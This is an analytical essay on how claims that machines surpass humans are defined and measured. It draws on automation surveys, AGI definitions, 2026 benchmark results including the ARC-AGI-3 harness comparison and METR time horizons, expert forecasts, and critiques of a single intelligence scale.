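A stronger claim covers a fixed list of tasks. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) took more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US Department of Labor classification of work, and experienced workers made over 60,000 evaluations of how well AI models did them. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, models succeeded about 60 per cent of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70 per cent of the time by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, they will succeed at most of the tasks 88 to 97 per cent of the time by 2030. But success here means "minimally sufficient quality", so a model could reach 97 per cent and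 still do every task worse than a good worker.

Claims about paid work often do not cover all of it. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom asked only about most professions. They later thought they should have specified whether this meant most professions or the professions in which most people work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly defines AGI mainly as the ability to do most economically valuable work. In *My AI Opinions*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander sets the threshold at 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, sets a stricter standard, requiring AGI to be better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

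In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked about every task and every occupation, including physical ones. They told respondents to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted as a jury member.

| Definition | Which activities | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| *Future progress in artificial intelligence* | Most professions | At least as good as a typical human |
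| Astral Codex Ten | 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Intelligent enough to do them |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Every mainly non-physical occupation | Better than a 90th-percentile professional |
| Full automation of labour, Grace and colleagues | Every occupation | Better and cheaper than human workers |
| Human-level machine intelligence, Grace and colleagues | Every task | Better and cheaper than human workers |
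| Superintelligence, Bostrom | Virtually all cognitive domains | Greatly better than humans |
| Ultraintelligent machine, Good | All intellectual activities | Far better than the cleverest person |
| Superiority in every respect | Everything people do | Better than anyone |

The definitions generally get stronger down the table, but a machine could meet some of the later ones without meeting every earlier one. Good's ultraintelligent machine need not be able to lay bricks, but every survey question about all occupations requires machines that can. Machines could also fill every job without any of them matching the best human mathematician, because the survey compares machines with human workers in general.

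A machine cannot literally surpass humans in every respect. It cannot be better than a person at serving on a jury as one of the accused's fellow citizens, or at remembering a human childhood. The strongest testable claim therefore leaves out activities in which people value having a human for its own sake. People can disagree about how many activities this excludes. Some patients might want a human nurse even if a machine made fewer mistakes, and whether the machine would then be the better nurse depends on what nursing is for.

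### The last five per cent

Machines that surpass humans in nearly everything can have very different consequences from machines that surpass them in everything. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes 95 days of the work instantaneous, but the other five still need people. The project now takes five days, which is 20 times as fast, and further improvements to the automated part cannot shorten it. In general, the greatest possible speed-up is 1 divided by the share of the work that still needs people.

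| Share of the work that becomes instantaneous | Greatest speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 95% | 20 times |
| 99% | 100 times |
| 100% | no limit from this cause |

If machines did their 95 per cent of the work ten times as fast as people instead of instantly, the project would take 14.5 days, a speed-up of about sevenfold. An increase from 95 to 99 per cent raises the maximum speed-up from 20-fold to 100-fold, though it looks minor on a chart of test scores.

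The calculation is based on the present mix of work. Laboratories could choose projects that need less human effort, or hire more people for the parts that machines can't do. Either change would raise the limit but not remove it.

Errors also add up. Mertens and colleagues projected success rates of 88 to 97 per cent per task for 2030. At those rates, a machine would complete a job of 20 tasks without a mistake only 8 to 54 per cent of the time. This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and nobody corrects them, but it shows why a job may still need supervision even when a machine's average score is high.

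Ord applied the same reasoning to AI research in his interview with Wiblin. In a passage that TraeAI reproduces, he said that even instantaneous programming might not change the timeline for AI very much, because the harder parts of research would remain. When Wiblin asked whether machines that replaced researchers completely would produce an intelligence explosion, Ord called this "quite plausible", though he saw other obstacles. In his view, the likelihood of an explosion depends largely on whether machines do all of the job or only part of it.

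### What the scores of 2026 establish

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scores near the maximum on tests that earlier models could barely attempt. FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. When the research organisation Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of the problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's score as 98 per cent. Epoch had by then issued a corrected set of 43 problems, so Astra solved all but one.

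Few mathematicians know enough fields to attempt all 43 problems, so Astra probably does better on them than any individual would. But somebody had already chosen the questions and made sure each had a definite answer. A research mathematician also has to decide what is worth proving, which the test doesn't measure.

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, measures the ability to learn something new. The player faces an unfamiliar turn-based game without instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, no leading model scored even 1 per cent. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a record of 30.16 per cent in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two sets of results because the foundation had tested the model with two different harnesses (the software that connects a model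 to a test).

With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from earlier steps, and software condenses long conversations to fit its memory.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
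| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning in OpenAI's preferred harness beat Astra with maximum reasoning in the standard one by 34 points. TNW also corrected a widespread comparison, repeated in its own launch coverage, between Astra's 99.9 per cent and the 7.8 per cent scored by OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol had used the Standard harness, so its score should be compared with Astra's 62.7 per cent in the same harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported how much the same two features helped Sol.

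The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models because they all work under the same conditions. But the higher score is better evidence of what machines can do, because the software that preserves a model's reasoning is part of the machine. People who take the test also remember what they were thinking a minute ago.

ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, whom it had not selected for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. With the Provider Adapter harness and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than this baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. It therefore learned these games in fewer moves than a typical successful volunteer, but this result is little guide to how it would compare with the best players.

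People were still much cheaper than Astra. ARC Prize paid them $115 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed, or less than $18 a game. Astra's 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817, enough to pay for more than a thousand human attempts. The surveys' definition of human-level machine intelligence requires machines to be cheaper as well as better than people, so Astra did not meet it even on this test. This may change quickly, because the cost of running a model at a given level of ability tends to fall.

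ARC Prize says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its games, however, have fixed rules and definite goals.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which has no maximum in principle. The time horizon is the length of the tasks that the model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In May 2026 METR put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more. METR could not be more precise because its tasks go up to only about 16 hours, so a better model could get much the same result.

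The tasks also leave out much of what makes long projects difficult. METR (2026) notes that they are all self-contained, while most projects that take people months require collaboration. None involves going back and forth with a person. Even a measured horizon of three years would not show whether a model could do someone's job for three years without help.

METR finds it plausible that AGI would have an infinite time horizon. Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that an infinite horizon would not show human-level intelligence. It would show only that a system did the kinds of task in METR's test with perfect reliability, however long they were. The system might still be unable to keep learning, to learn from few examples or to think creatively, since METR does not test these abilities. The two claims are compatible, because an infinite horizon could be necessary for AGI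 without being sufficient.

People who disagree about when machines will surpass humans may agree about how machines will score on tests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared forecasters who expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030 with those who expected it later. The two groups predicted the year's results about equally well, and the slight advantage of the group with later dates was small enough to be chance. They disagree mainly about how much we can infer from a high score about a machine's other abilities.

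### What AI researchers expect

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has asked AI researchers when machines will be able to do every task and, as a separate question, every job. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives results from the fourth survey, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The table shows the year by which the combined forecasts give a 50 per cent chance of each.

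| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The second date should not be later than the first, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. Grace and colleagues told respondents in both questions to "think feasibility, not adoption", yet *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* explains the gap by saying that full automation also requires companies to deploy the machines.

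Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they mention a difference in how respondents were prepared. Before estimating when all occupations would be automatable, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. This made them think about the hardest cases, which determine when every job could be automated. Their later dates may therefore be more carefully considered, though the survey did not test this.

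Another change of wording also had a large effect. In 2023, some respondents were asked for the year in which human-level machine intelligence would reach a given probability, and their combined forecast gave it a 50% chance within 17 years. Others were asked for the probability by a given year, and their combined forecast gave it a 50% chance within 34 years. Because wording can double the forecast time, the change in forecasts over the years is more informative than any single date. When asked the same question about tasks, respondents gave a 50% chance within 45 years in 2016 and within 18 years in 2024.

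AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for the latest survey, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in the journals and conferences from which AI Impacts took the names. Few people gave up halfway in 2023, when 95 per cent of those who answered at least one question reached the last page, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. This completion rate doesn't show whether the nine in ten who never replied to the latest survey would have answered differently.

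The researchers may also have misjudged which tasks are hard. In 2023 they placed both wiring a house and proving publishable mathematical theorems among the tasks AI would take longest to master. Less than three years later, people still wired houses, but OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved longstanding problems in mathematics, such as the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks of points and lines.

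Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how likely it was that an argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. The argument was that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer in both 2022 and 2023 was an "even chance". If the speed-up came only from automating existing work, "nearly all" would have to mean more than 90 per cent of it, even if machines did their share instantly.

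The median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of human-level machine intelligence, and a 60 per cent chance within thirty. Müller and Bostrom had asked a similar question about most professions, and their medians were 10 and 75 per cent. The thirty-year median was 50 per cent among the 100 most cited researchers and 90 per cent among people from the AGI conferences. Many experts therefore think that machines could overtake human workers and then remain only moderately ahead of them for decades.

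*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports a similar division among 25 leading researchers interviewed in August and September 2025. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading AI companies. Company researchers see more unpublished results, but they also work for organisations that benefit when people expect such growth.

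The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives later dates than the respondents to AI Impacts' question about tasks, although the panel's definition of AGI leaves out mainly physical work. In the June 2026 update, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert put AGI at 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) put it at 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. Panel members gave a median chance of 80 per cent that most of the panel would agree it had arrived by then. The experts' answers therefore imply roughly a 40 per cent chance (half of 80) of AGI by 2050, and even odds somewhat later.

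Readers can easily mistake such answers for simple probabilities. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, experts expected 23 per cent of the panel to choose a "rapid" scenario as the closest description of AI in 2030. The institute first described this as a 23 per cent chance that the scenario would happen, then corrected the wording after criticism. The experts were predicting how the panel would judge the state of AI, and the scenario a panel member chooses only has to fit better than the alternatives.

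Forecasts based on weaker definitions tend to give earlier dates. Alexander gives a 50 per cent chance that by 2034 AI will be intelligent enough for 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs. He allows for a delay before AI does even half of those jobs, and gives a 50 per cent chance that the delay will be under ten years. According to Wiblin, Ord thinks AGI could easily be more than a decade away.

Whether the event has already happened can depend on how it is defined. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a survey of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews in early October 2026. AGI meant a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-educated person, and 22 per cent said it already existed. Only 6 per cent said that superintelligence, defined as considerably better than the best human experts, already existed. Alliancy's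 *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* adds that 70 per cent thought superintelligence would need a fundamental breakthrough. With so few respondents, each figure could easily be several points off, but the gap between 22 and 6 per cent is too large to dismiss.

### If intelligence has no single scale

All these comparisons assume that it makes sense to call a machine more capable than a person. Kevin Kelly, who had criticised Kurzweil's chart of milestones, disputed this assumption in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay for Wired. He argued that intelligence is a collection of many kinds of thinking, so nobody can rank humans and machines on a single scale. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, which few people could do, but nobody would call it more intelligent than a person. Kelly also argued that every mind, like every tool, involves trade-offs, and that a general-purpose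 mind cannot beat specialised ones at everything.

The computer scientist François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, disputes what the scale should measure. As Ord explains, Chollet argued in 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a system uses inputs such as training data and computing power to learn a wide variety of skills, rather than how many skills it has. By this standard, a model that plays a new game in fewer moves than a person might still be less intelligent, because it first needed far more text and computing power than any child does.

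The best reply to Kelly is that a machine can surpass people in everything without a single scale to compare them on. Suppose a person scores 5 for mathematics and 5 for cooking, while a machine scores 9 and 3. Which is better overall depends on how much weight each skill deserves, and people may never agree on that. If the machine scores 9 and 6, it is better overall whatever the weights. This comparison requires only a judgement about who is better at each skill, so the two scores do not need comparable units and "intelligence" does not need to measure anything.

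Kelly's point about trade-offs does not rule this out either. A specialised chess program may always beat a general-purpose machine at chess, but the general-purpose machine can run the chess program. The survey definition requires only that "machines" can do every task, so a collection of specialised ones would satisfy it. Trade-offs keep humans ahead in a field only if the best specialist in it is a person, and Kelly gives no reason to expect this to last.

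Ord's objection is a bigger problem for the mathematical models of an intelligence explosion. An equation such as dA/dt = kAʳ needs a single number, A, for a machine's capability. Ord points out that researchers haven't agreed on how to rank AI systems by intelligence or how to turn a ranking into numbers. The claim that machines will surpass humans in every respect requires neither, so it is easier to state than the equations that are supposed to lead to it.

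Superiority in every respect is much harder to establish than superiority on tests, because nobody has a complete list of the respects. A machine that scores high on a hundred tests might still do badly on the next one. Even being better at everything wouldn't guarantee winning every contest. Ord notes that an optimal reasoner can lose an unbalanced game. A perfect chess player who starts without a queen might lose to a grandmaster. A single clear exception is enough to refute the claim of superiority in every respect for the machines of a given year, and in 2026 LeCun could still cite driving a car in all conditions.
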